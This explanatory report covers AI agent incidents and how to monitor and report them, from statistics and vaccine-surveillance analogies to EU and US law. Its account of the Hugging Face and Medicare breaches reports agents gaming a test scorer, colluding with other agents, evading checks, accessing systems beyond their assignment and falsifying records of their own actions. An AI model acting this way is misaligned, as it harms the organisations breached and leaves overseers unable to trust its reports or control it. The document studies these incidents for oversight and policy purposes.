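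Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The monitoring tools partly worked, raising two alarms before the intrusion, but staff then failed to revise their view of what the agents might do. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

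In the Australian case, nobody raised an alarm at the time. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying this happened during "an internal evaluation". The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

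OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails the government released to parliament. On 10 September, 84 days after the event, the company emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at the agency that runs the portal read the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. OpenAI said it took so long because it was checking the facts.

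The government's own systems had not detected the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the access "might not have been discovered" without the email.

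The Hugging Face intrusion prompted OpenAI to search billions of old evaluation and training runs, which is how it found the Medicare case. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a surge after July 2026 even if the agents had misbehaved no more often than before, because OpenAI was reporting a larger share of incidents.

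The record may still be incomplete. Fortune (2026) described a report by outside researchers who traced agent activity on a German wiki in June. The activity stopped after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI staff probably knew about it. The company apparently had not disclosed the activity.

The search could eventually supply both a count of events and the exposure over which they occurred. But a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false flags per billion runs that people would have to check. OpenAI told ITPro that it had so far found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, so the count of events that severe was still one (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

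### How little one event fixes a rate

Suppose two analysts estimate how often a run leads to a serious intrusion. One expects 0.1 events per million runs and the other expects 5. Each gives that prior the weight of one million runs. One event then occurs in a further million runs, and both analysts apply the gamma-Poisson update from the robotaxi section:

low estimate = (0.1 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.55 per million

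high estimate = (5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 3 per million

The first analyst's estimate rises more than fivefold. The second's falls by 40%, because that analyst expected five events and saw one. If they advised the same company, the first might respond to the intrusion by recommending tighter limits on agents and the second by recommending looser ones, though neither has made a mistake.

The next table shows how many events in that further million runs it would take to bring the analysts together.

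| Events | Low estimate | High estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 49 | 24.55 | 27 | 1.1 |

Their estimates come within 10% of each other only after 49 events. More runs without an event would lower both estimates but leave the ratio between them at 50. Ignoring the priors doesn't help much, because one event in a million runs gives a 95% interval for the rate of 0.025 to 5.6 per million, which includes both analysts' starting points.

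The conclusion also depends on whether the record is complete. Exactly one event in a million runs has a 9.0% chance at the low rate and a 3.4% chance at the high rate, so it favours the low rate by a factor of about 2.7. If other events may have gone unnoticed, the analysts know only that there was at least one. That has a 9.5% chance at the low rate and a 99.3% chance at the high rate, so it favours the high rate by a factor of about ten. The access to the Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks, which suggests that "at least one" is often the more accurate description.

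The update also assumes that runs are independent, which they were not at Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the message board joined the attack, most of them soon after other agents had posted a way in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 50,000, counting each participating agent as an event gives a rate of 1.4%, and counting the whole attack as one event gives 0.002%. The 1.4% rate comes from agents that could read one another's messages, so it would be a poor forecast for a customer who runs a single agent.

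### What METR's investigation adds

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating why the agents had done this, which they could not learn from a count of intrusions. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have this unintended defect. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found the shared message board and began to work together. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, hoping to deceive it. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject improper solutions. They spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI's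 version of the test did not include it.

OpenAI's technical report supports the explanation with figures. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. An overseer who knows this can remove such tasks, or watch the runs that contain them, without waiting for a second attack.

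METR also found that requests from other agents influenced agents' behaviour. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI would therefore have reason to isolate agents from one another as well as repair the tasks, because the two measures address different causes.

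At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of the agent's own actions, which matters for every monitor that relies on an agent's transcript. The cases that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI means logs other than the transcripts it gave METR.

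The investigation covered only dates that OpenAI chose, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the planned repairs would succeed. It could not run the main research model, so it could not test the effect of changing one condition at a time. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published text, but METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise.

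METR had so much text to read that it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that training by reward gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

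The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. OpenAI's report covers part of this. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that such probing became more common during one training run for the main model. It also repeated the test with the software and instructions that customers receive, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This comparison is better causal evidence than a reconstruction of events because OpenAI changed the conditions itself. However, it is preliminary, and no outside group has reported repeating it.

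### When to count and when to investigate

Causal investigation works best when a harm has happened once and its conditions can be changed. The two analysts could disagree about whether the rate is 0.55 or 3 per million and still agree to stop giving agents impossible tasks and a shared place to leave messages. Neither estimate would apply to the system after that change.

Statistical updating is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the right cause. Investigators who know the outcome can nearly always construct a plausible chain of events leading to it, but they rarely look as closely at the runs in which the same conditions held and no incident occurred. Waymo, for example, repaired a real fault behind its cars' school-bus violations, but it could only measure how much the repair had helped by counting violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

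An investigation can also identify what to count. After July 2026, OpenAI could usefully count runs with an unsolvable task and access to shared software, rather than all runs. If it completed 3,000 of those without an intrusion, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the intrusion rate at one in 1,000. Counting milder misbehaviour is quicker, but it has the same weakness as counting minor crashes. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed afterwards, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data.

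*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, including those in training and testing, and require independent investigations of the serious ones. These reports would give overseers more events to learn from, but current legal thresholds, covered in the next section, exclude many near misses.

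### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way for developers to estimate the rate before the first incident, using a test far smaller than real use. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model gives a specified harmful response. Most of these probabilities are so small that the response may never appear in the test. The method then extrapolates from how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

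The extrapolation relies on the statistics of extreme values. If the upper tail is well behaved, −ln(−ln *p*) for the riskiest query rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. In the made-up example below, the developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the rest. Each tenfold increase in queries divides −ln *p* by 1.5.

| Queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Chance of the harmful response |
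|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful response, but the forecast is that a million queries would include a query that elicits one about 7% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second measurement were 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the last row would be about 1 in 180.

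Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets of queries up to about 1,000 times as large as those used to make the forecasts. They could anticipate several kinds of unwanted behaviour at that scale. This tests the extrapolation but doesn't validate the forecasts against real incidents, because the larger sets came from the same kind of source as the original queries.

The Hugging Face intrusion would have been hard to forecast with this method. Extrapolation assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones and that the model's response to one query does not alter the next. In July, an agent that arrived late found credentials, tools and requests left by hundreds of others, so a forecast from isolated runs would have described the likely behavior of the first agent but not of the seven-hundredth. Developers could test the method on the runs that OpenAI is now searching, by forecasting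 from a small early sample and comparing the forecast with the incidents found in the rest.

### CENTRY and the sources of risk

CENTRY, which Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed in November 2026, tries to combine statistical updating with the search for causes. It defines risk as expected harm, the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its severity. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance and a severity of 1,000 contributes as much as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a severity of 1. CENTRY then divides the total among three sources:

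total risk ≈ dataset risk + hardware risk + model risk

The overseer cannot observe any of these quantities directly, so CENTRY treats the three sources as hidden states that change slowly and estimates them from the system's behaviour. It repeatedly predicts the system's next interactions, measures how far the actual ones differ from its predictions, infers which source could explain the difference, and updates its estimates. If the estimated risk from one source exceeds its budget, CENTRY changes how the system uses that source, for instance by switching to another dataset or model.

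If CENTRY had been applied to OpenAI's tests, it might have registered a surprise when agents that normally used a service to install software began filling it with messages. It would then have had to attribute the surprise to a source. The defective tasks arguably belong to the dataset and the agents' persistence to the model, but either source could produce the same rise in total risk. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not determine how to divide the risk between sources.

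Several causes of the intrusion also fall outside the three sources. The agents influenced one another, the test ran without the usual safeguards, and staff did not act on early alarms. Banerjee and Raju call their version a restricted first approximation and allow for further components, such as human oversight and interactions among AI systems, but someone would have to know in advance that these components mattered.

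CENTRY sets its priors from ratings of each source. With only one serious event, those ratings would dominate the result, as the two analysts' priors did. The model can also learn from records that link a behaviour to an established cause, so investigations like METR's could improve it, but few such investigations exist.

Banerjee and Raju prove limits on false alarms, detection delay and total risk, each under stated assumptions. They also give an illustrative example, but they do not list a test on real incidents among the paper's contributions, so CENTRY is not yet validated against such incidents. A first check could use OpenAI's records from May to July 2026, with the cause hidden, to see whether CENTRY would have raised the estimated risk before 11 July and attributed it to the tasks.

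## What European and American law requires providers to monitor and report

OpenAI voluntarily invited outside investigators after the Hugging Face intrusion and chose which dates they could examine. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some monitoring and reporting. The European Union's AI Act imposes three duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or models and market them under their own names.

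| Provision | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on the system after release, under a written plan |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Track, document and report serious incidents |

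A system is high-risk if it does a task listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety-critical part of certain products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Cars are also in Annex I, but in a part to which Articles 72 and 73 do not apply, so a robotaxi company's duties would come from vehicle law. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people tell it about suicidal thoughts, though Article 55 may cover the model behind it.

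### The monitoring plan

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires post-market monitoring, meaning a provider must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. According to *Recital 155*, the purpose is to let providers learn from experience and correct faults in time. Where relevant, they should also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

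Each provider must write a monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for it. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same law, describe the template as voluntary and state that providers gain flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation.

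Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has already published its own guides. Guide 13, as summarized on Mondaq, describes a monitoring system that captures and logs indicators, raises automatic alerts and displays the results to supervisors. The provider monitors the indicators continuously and periodically tests speed and accuracy. The monitoring plan includes a contingency plan and training for supervisors. AESIA also warns that performance can suffer as the training data ages.

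The summary mentions no statistical method, denominator or alert threshold, and neither Article 73's incident rules nor the amended provision on monitoring plans sets any of these. A provider could therefore have a complete plan and still use a useless monitor, for example one that raises a false alarm every day, as in Singh's simulation, or takes a year to detect a 50% rise in harm, as in the pharmacy example.

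Regulators have some reason not to prescribe a method, since the NIST workshops found few validated ones. But a rule could still require every plan to state the expected harm rate, the unit of exposure, the false-alarm limit and how quickly the monitor should detect a given increase in the harm rate. An authority could then test the monitor on simulated data before anyone was harmed.

### Serious incidents and the deadlines for reporting them

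A single serious incident triggers the reporting duty. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

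| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", a breach of EU law affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, because the European Union's *Article 73* normally requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide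 the cause. The authority has seven days from the provider's notification to take appropriate measures.

A causal link is hard to establish when the harm is visible only in aggregate data, like the extra readmissions that no clinician could distinguish from chance. The Act sets no probability threshold for a reasonably likely link, and a provider that examines one case at a time might never suspect the system. A provider that monitors poorly under Article 72 will therefore find less to report under Article 73.

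The European Commission's guidance on these rules was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft and a reporting form on 26 September, eight weeks late (*AI Act*, 2025). The final guidance was still missing when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed progress in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026. The draft lists drops in accuracy among possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. Statistical evidence could therefore start the process, but the provider would still have to link the drop to a harm.

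*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open problem, which is whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Waymo's school-bus violations could be recorded as one software fault or as more than 20 events, and a trend based on such records would depend on the choice.

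Reporting deadlines also don't make detection faster. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's access to the Medicare portal 84 days after the event, and its security team had taken up to 55 of those days to document the access. Even with a 15-day limit starting from that documentation, the total could have been as long as 70 days. Automatic monitors miss many incidents even in well-instrumented services. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

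### Whether the high-risk duties apply yet

The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* interprets the amendments as bringing the duties in both articles forward for some Annex I products.

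Most providers may nonetheless have nothing to do yet, because the postponed part of the Act contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates from almost the whole Act, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exemption covers every high-risk system on sale today. It ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

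This exemption suits products whose risks change only when their design changes. An AI system can become less accurate even if its design stays the same, as the mortgage model frozen in 2015 did when refinancing patterns changed. The rule therefore exempts old, unchanged systems from monitoring, even though this drift is one of the main reasons to monitor them.

The reports will also go to different bodies. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it generally reports to the AI Office, part of the Commission. Other providers report to national authorities, and FPF found that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while medical-device law covers deaths and injuries, so an analyst would have to combine two records to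 see all the reported harm from one hospital system.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission issued a reporting form for these incidents in November 2025.

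Article 55 does not define undue delay in days. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary and sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category missing from Article 73. Providers may rely on the code to show that they comply, but the Omnibus recitals state that such codes create no legal presumption of compliance.

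Providers must "keep track of" incidents but not exposure, so the AI Office could not calculate a harm rate from a provider's reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Both laws define these models partly by the computing power used to train them. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's law adopts California's definition of a "critical safety incident".

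| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| What the state publishes | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | A yearly report by a new oversight office |

The definition covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which California defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or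 monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The EU definition covers more harms than California's but fewer warning signs. A suicide to which a chatbot indirectly led would fit the EU definition, which covers any death, but probably not California's, because nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. Deception that harmed no one could be reportable in California but not in the EU, where the definition does not cover near misses.

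Neither American law solves the problem of exposure, so the yearly publications could not show whether the models had become more dangerous.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under these rules

California officials said the intrusion by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI. The agents did not kill or injure anyone. The provision on deception was the closest fit, because METR found that agents had tried to deceive the test's scorer and that some had falsified records of their actions. But that deception would have been reportable only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

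OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, but commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Hennis (2026) doubts that it did in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's website. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

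The legal text allows both views. Copying private code is not obviously "serious harm to property", and none of the other listed harms fits much better. The Act also largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. If every agent had used the research model, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting.

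GovAI observes that the public learned of this and similar incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, rather than through the reporting laws.

### High thresholds or near misses

One argument for high reporting thresholds is that they limit the burden on providers. The Omnibus recitals describe complying with the AI Act as more burdensome than expected, and they warn against overlapping supervision. Another argument is confidentiality. An early report of an agent's intrusion may describe a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, which would help other attackers if the report leaked. That risk is a strong reason to restrict who may read reports, but a weaker reason not to require them.

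Too many trivial reports would be a more serious problem. A developer whose agents complete a million runs a day, with a near miss in one run out of 10,000, would file 36,500 reports a year. An office with ten analysts, each reading two reports a day, would get through about 4,400 of them, or 12%, and could easily miss the important ones.

Near misses are both useful and a burden because there are many of them. If the developer reported only the most serious 1%, the office would receive about 30 a month. If an update halved the rate, the count would fall to about 15. At the old rate, a count that low would occur by chance in less than 1% of months. The office could not detect such a change from major intrusions, of which OpenAI has found one. The developer would have to report the number of runs along with the count, and the count, like a count of minor crashes, might not predict serious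 harm.

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The Hugging Face case supports GovAI's call for mandatory near-miss reports, because California's threshold excluded it even though METR could identify specific causes. A narrow definition of reportable near misses, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's system, would have covered the case without requiring a report on every failed attempt.

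Companies also need a reason to look for incidents. A developer that searches billions of old runs, as OpenAI did, ends up with a worse public record than one that never searches. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file. GovAI suggests piloting some legal protection for candid, early reports. Such protection would need limits, or a company could use a quick report to escape responsibility for a failure it should have prevented.

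When a company releases a model's weights openly, other people run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see what happens and so can't report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the businesses that deploy models and agents as well as those that train them.

The dispute over investigations is partly about who can be trusted to find the cause. Article 73 has the provider investigate its own incidents in cooperation with the authorities. The provider can do this quickly and knows the system best, but it also has an interest in a narrow explanation. GovAI recommends independent investigations, and the school-bus case shows what they can add. Waymo's recall concerned only its software, while the NTSB described the remote assistant's mistake.

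Independent investigations are expensive, and few people have the skills for them. Even METR had to delegate much of its reading to an AI model. These limits are a reason to reserve full investigations for a few cases a year. They also make it more important to preserve evidence until investigators arrive, so GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends that the law require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had attacked it. If developers also had to preserve the number of comparable runs that ended without an incident, investigators could check whether a suspected cause was present in those runs too.

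## Vaccine safety surveillance and how AI monitoring differs from it

The laws in the previous section require companies to report incidents, but not how much people use their systems. Reports about vaccines in the US have the same gap, which health agencies fill with a second source of data. Researchers who design reporting systems for AI often model them on this arrangement.

### Voluntary reports and linked health records

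The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collects reports of health problems that follow a vaccination. Patients and relatives can report whatever they notice, while manufacturers and health professionals have some duties to report. Because anyone can report any health problem after a vaccination, VAERS can reveal reactions nobody was looking for.

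In late 1998, US infants began receiving RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, VAERS had received reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that formal studies then found the risk was more than 20 times as high in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination as among unvaccinated infants. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the market.

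VAERS can raise such a suspicion, but it usually cannot show how common a reaction is. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that the number of people who received a vaccine is usually unavailable, with COVID-19 vaccines as a notable exception. The reporting rate is also unknown, so two of the three terms in the incident equation are missing. Changes in what the data include can also affect counts. According to VAERS, the public data contained only the first report on each patient until 8 May 2025, when follow-up reports were added. This would raise the number of reports even if no more patients had fallen ill.

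The second source is the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a collaboration between CDC and health-care organisations that began in 1990. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 13 member sites. The VSD links each patient's vaccinations to later diagnoses from clinics, emergency departments and hospitals. Researchers therefore know how many people received a vaccine and can compare them with people who did not.

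Health agencies use the two sources together. In 2005, soon after US adolescents began receiving Menactra, a meningitis vaccine, VAERS received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The VSD was already monitoring the vaccine and showed no increase in the disorder. The numbers were too small to establish whether the vaccine raised the risk, but they were reassuring enough for vaccination to continue while researchers planned a larger study.

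Linked records can also mislead. When Davis and other VSD researchers tested their method on past data, an older whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier trials had suggested. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures while doctors were switching to the newer vaccine. The expected result appeared only after the researchers corrected for this trend. Chatbot monitoring has the same weakness, since changing the classifier can make it look as if the users have changed.

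### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

VSD researchers check their data every week, so they need a test that allows for repeated checks. Their first test compared the hypothesis that the vaccine adds no risk with the hypothesis that it multiplies the risk by a number chosen in advance. The result turned out to depend too heavily on that number. Suppose researchers expect 100 seizures and observe 120. That count is about 6.5 times as likely if the vaccine raises the risk by 20% as it is if the vaccine adds no risk. But it is about 20 million times less likely if the vaccine doubles the risk than if it adds none. A team testing for a doubling would therefore conclude that the vaccine was safe.

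Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this by letting the data choose the number. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase in risk fits the observed count best. If *μ* is the expected number of events and *c* is the larger number observed, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

LLR = (*μ* − *c*) + *c* × ln(*c*/*μ*)

With 2 events expected and 6 observed, the log-likelihood ratio is −4 + 6 × ln 3, or about 2.6. A tripled risk fits the data best, and the data are about 13 times as likely under a tripled risk as under no added risk.

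Whether 2.6 is high enough for a signal depends on how long researchers plan to continue surveillance and on the smallest number of events they allow to trigger a signal, both of which they choose before they start. They measure the length of surveillance by the number of events they would expect over the whole period if the vaccine added no risk. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated the boundaries that keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%.

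| Expected events over the whole period | Minimum events for a signal | Boundary | Do 6 events against 2 expected cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3.16 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 2.57 | Yes, narrowly |
| 20 | 1 | 3.63 | No |
| 20 | 3 | 3.29 | No |

If the researchers checked only once, when they expected 2 events, they would see 6 or more by chance 1.7% of the time. Most of the boundaries are stricter than that because the researchers check repeatedly. A seventh event would raise the ratio to 3.8 and cross all four boundaries.

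Without a minimum, a single event can trigger a signal if it occurs early enough, which under the third row's boundary means before the expected count reaches about 0.01. Ruling out such early signals allows a lower boundary later. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, raising the minimum from one event to three increases the chance of detection in the longer period from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average wait. Kulldorff and Silva consider a minimum of 3 to 6 events reasonable. They care more about the wait than about the total length of surveillance, because most people receiving a harmful product are outside the monitored population, and an earlier warning protects them too.

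The test would also help the pharmacy chain from the first section, which expects 10 harmful events a month. With a 20-month period and a minimum of three events, it would detect a harm rate that had been double the expected rate since release in about four weeks on average, and a rate 50% above expected in about three months. The chain's stricter monthly rule, with a similar limit on false alarms, took 2.3 months and 12 months respectively, because it discarded the evidence from earlier months.

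Tests on known risks support the method. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of the method on records from about eight million insured people over six years. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two negative controls, which were drugs that researchers did not expect to cause the harm.

### From a seizure signal to new advice

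In 2005, the United States began using MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. It replaced two separate injections, one for chickenpox and one for the other three diseases. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) monitored MMRV from the start and detected more seizures than expected, almost all of them caused by fever. The seizures peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination.

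Earlier VSD research had linked the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to seizures, so to test whether the new combined vaccine, MMRV, was worse, the researchers compared children who received it with children who received the two separate injections. The risk of seizures was 1.98 times as high with MMRV (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analyses confirmed the finding, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines changed its recommendation. CDC then advised separate injections for the first dose at ages 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine.

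Further analyses matter because weekly monitoring uses simple data. According to *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy*, early samples are usually too small to adjust properly for other differences between the groups, so a large study should follow. In AI monitoring, an alarm often leads straight to a software change, and nobody studies whether the old version was worse.

### Testing who is over-represented among reports

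VSD-style monitoring needs an expected count, which most overseers of AI systems lack. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs less information. It uses reports from people who believe a system harmed them, and checks whether any group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people the system affects. An overseer needs to know the make-up of the affected population, but not the overall harm rate or reporting rate.

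Suppose a group makes up 20% of a lender's applicants and 35% of the people who report unfair refusals. It is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Two things can produce this excess:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

The relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harmful event, divided by the same figure for the whole population. If the overseer assumes that relative reporting is at most 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

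A news story that makes everyone twice as likely to report does not affect the result, because each group's share of the reports stays the same, but a campaign that encourages only one group to report does. If relative reporting could be as high as 1.75, the same excess would not be evidence of extra harm. The overseer cannot determine the limit on relative reporting from the reports, and so has to justify it with other evidence.

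Dai and colleagues run an e-process for each group to allow for reports that arrive one at a time, and they raise the threshold to account for the number of groups. They applied this to past VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, took each group's expected share from vaccination statistics, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. The table shows how many reports the test needed to raise an alarm and the date in 2021 when it would have done so.

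| Over-representation to detect | Males aged 18 to 29 | Males aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| More than 2.5 times | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| More than 3 times | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk, so the test picked the right groups from relatively few reports. But the researchers already knew to examine myocarditis, while an overseer in early 2021 would have needed a reason to choose it. The test also compares a group's share of reports with its share of vaccinated people, without accounting for how often its members normally develop the condition. If young men are more prone to myocarditis even without vaccination, they could be over-represented even if the vaccine caused none of the cases.

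The second experiment used US mortgage applications made to three large lenders in 2019. It defined harm as being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No real reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated reports from refused applicants under different assumptions about who would complain. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

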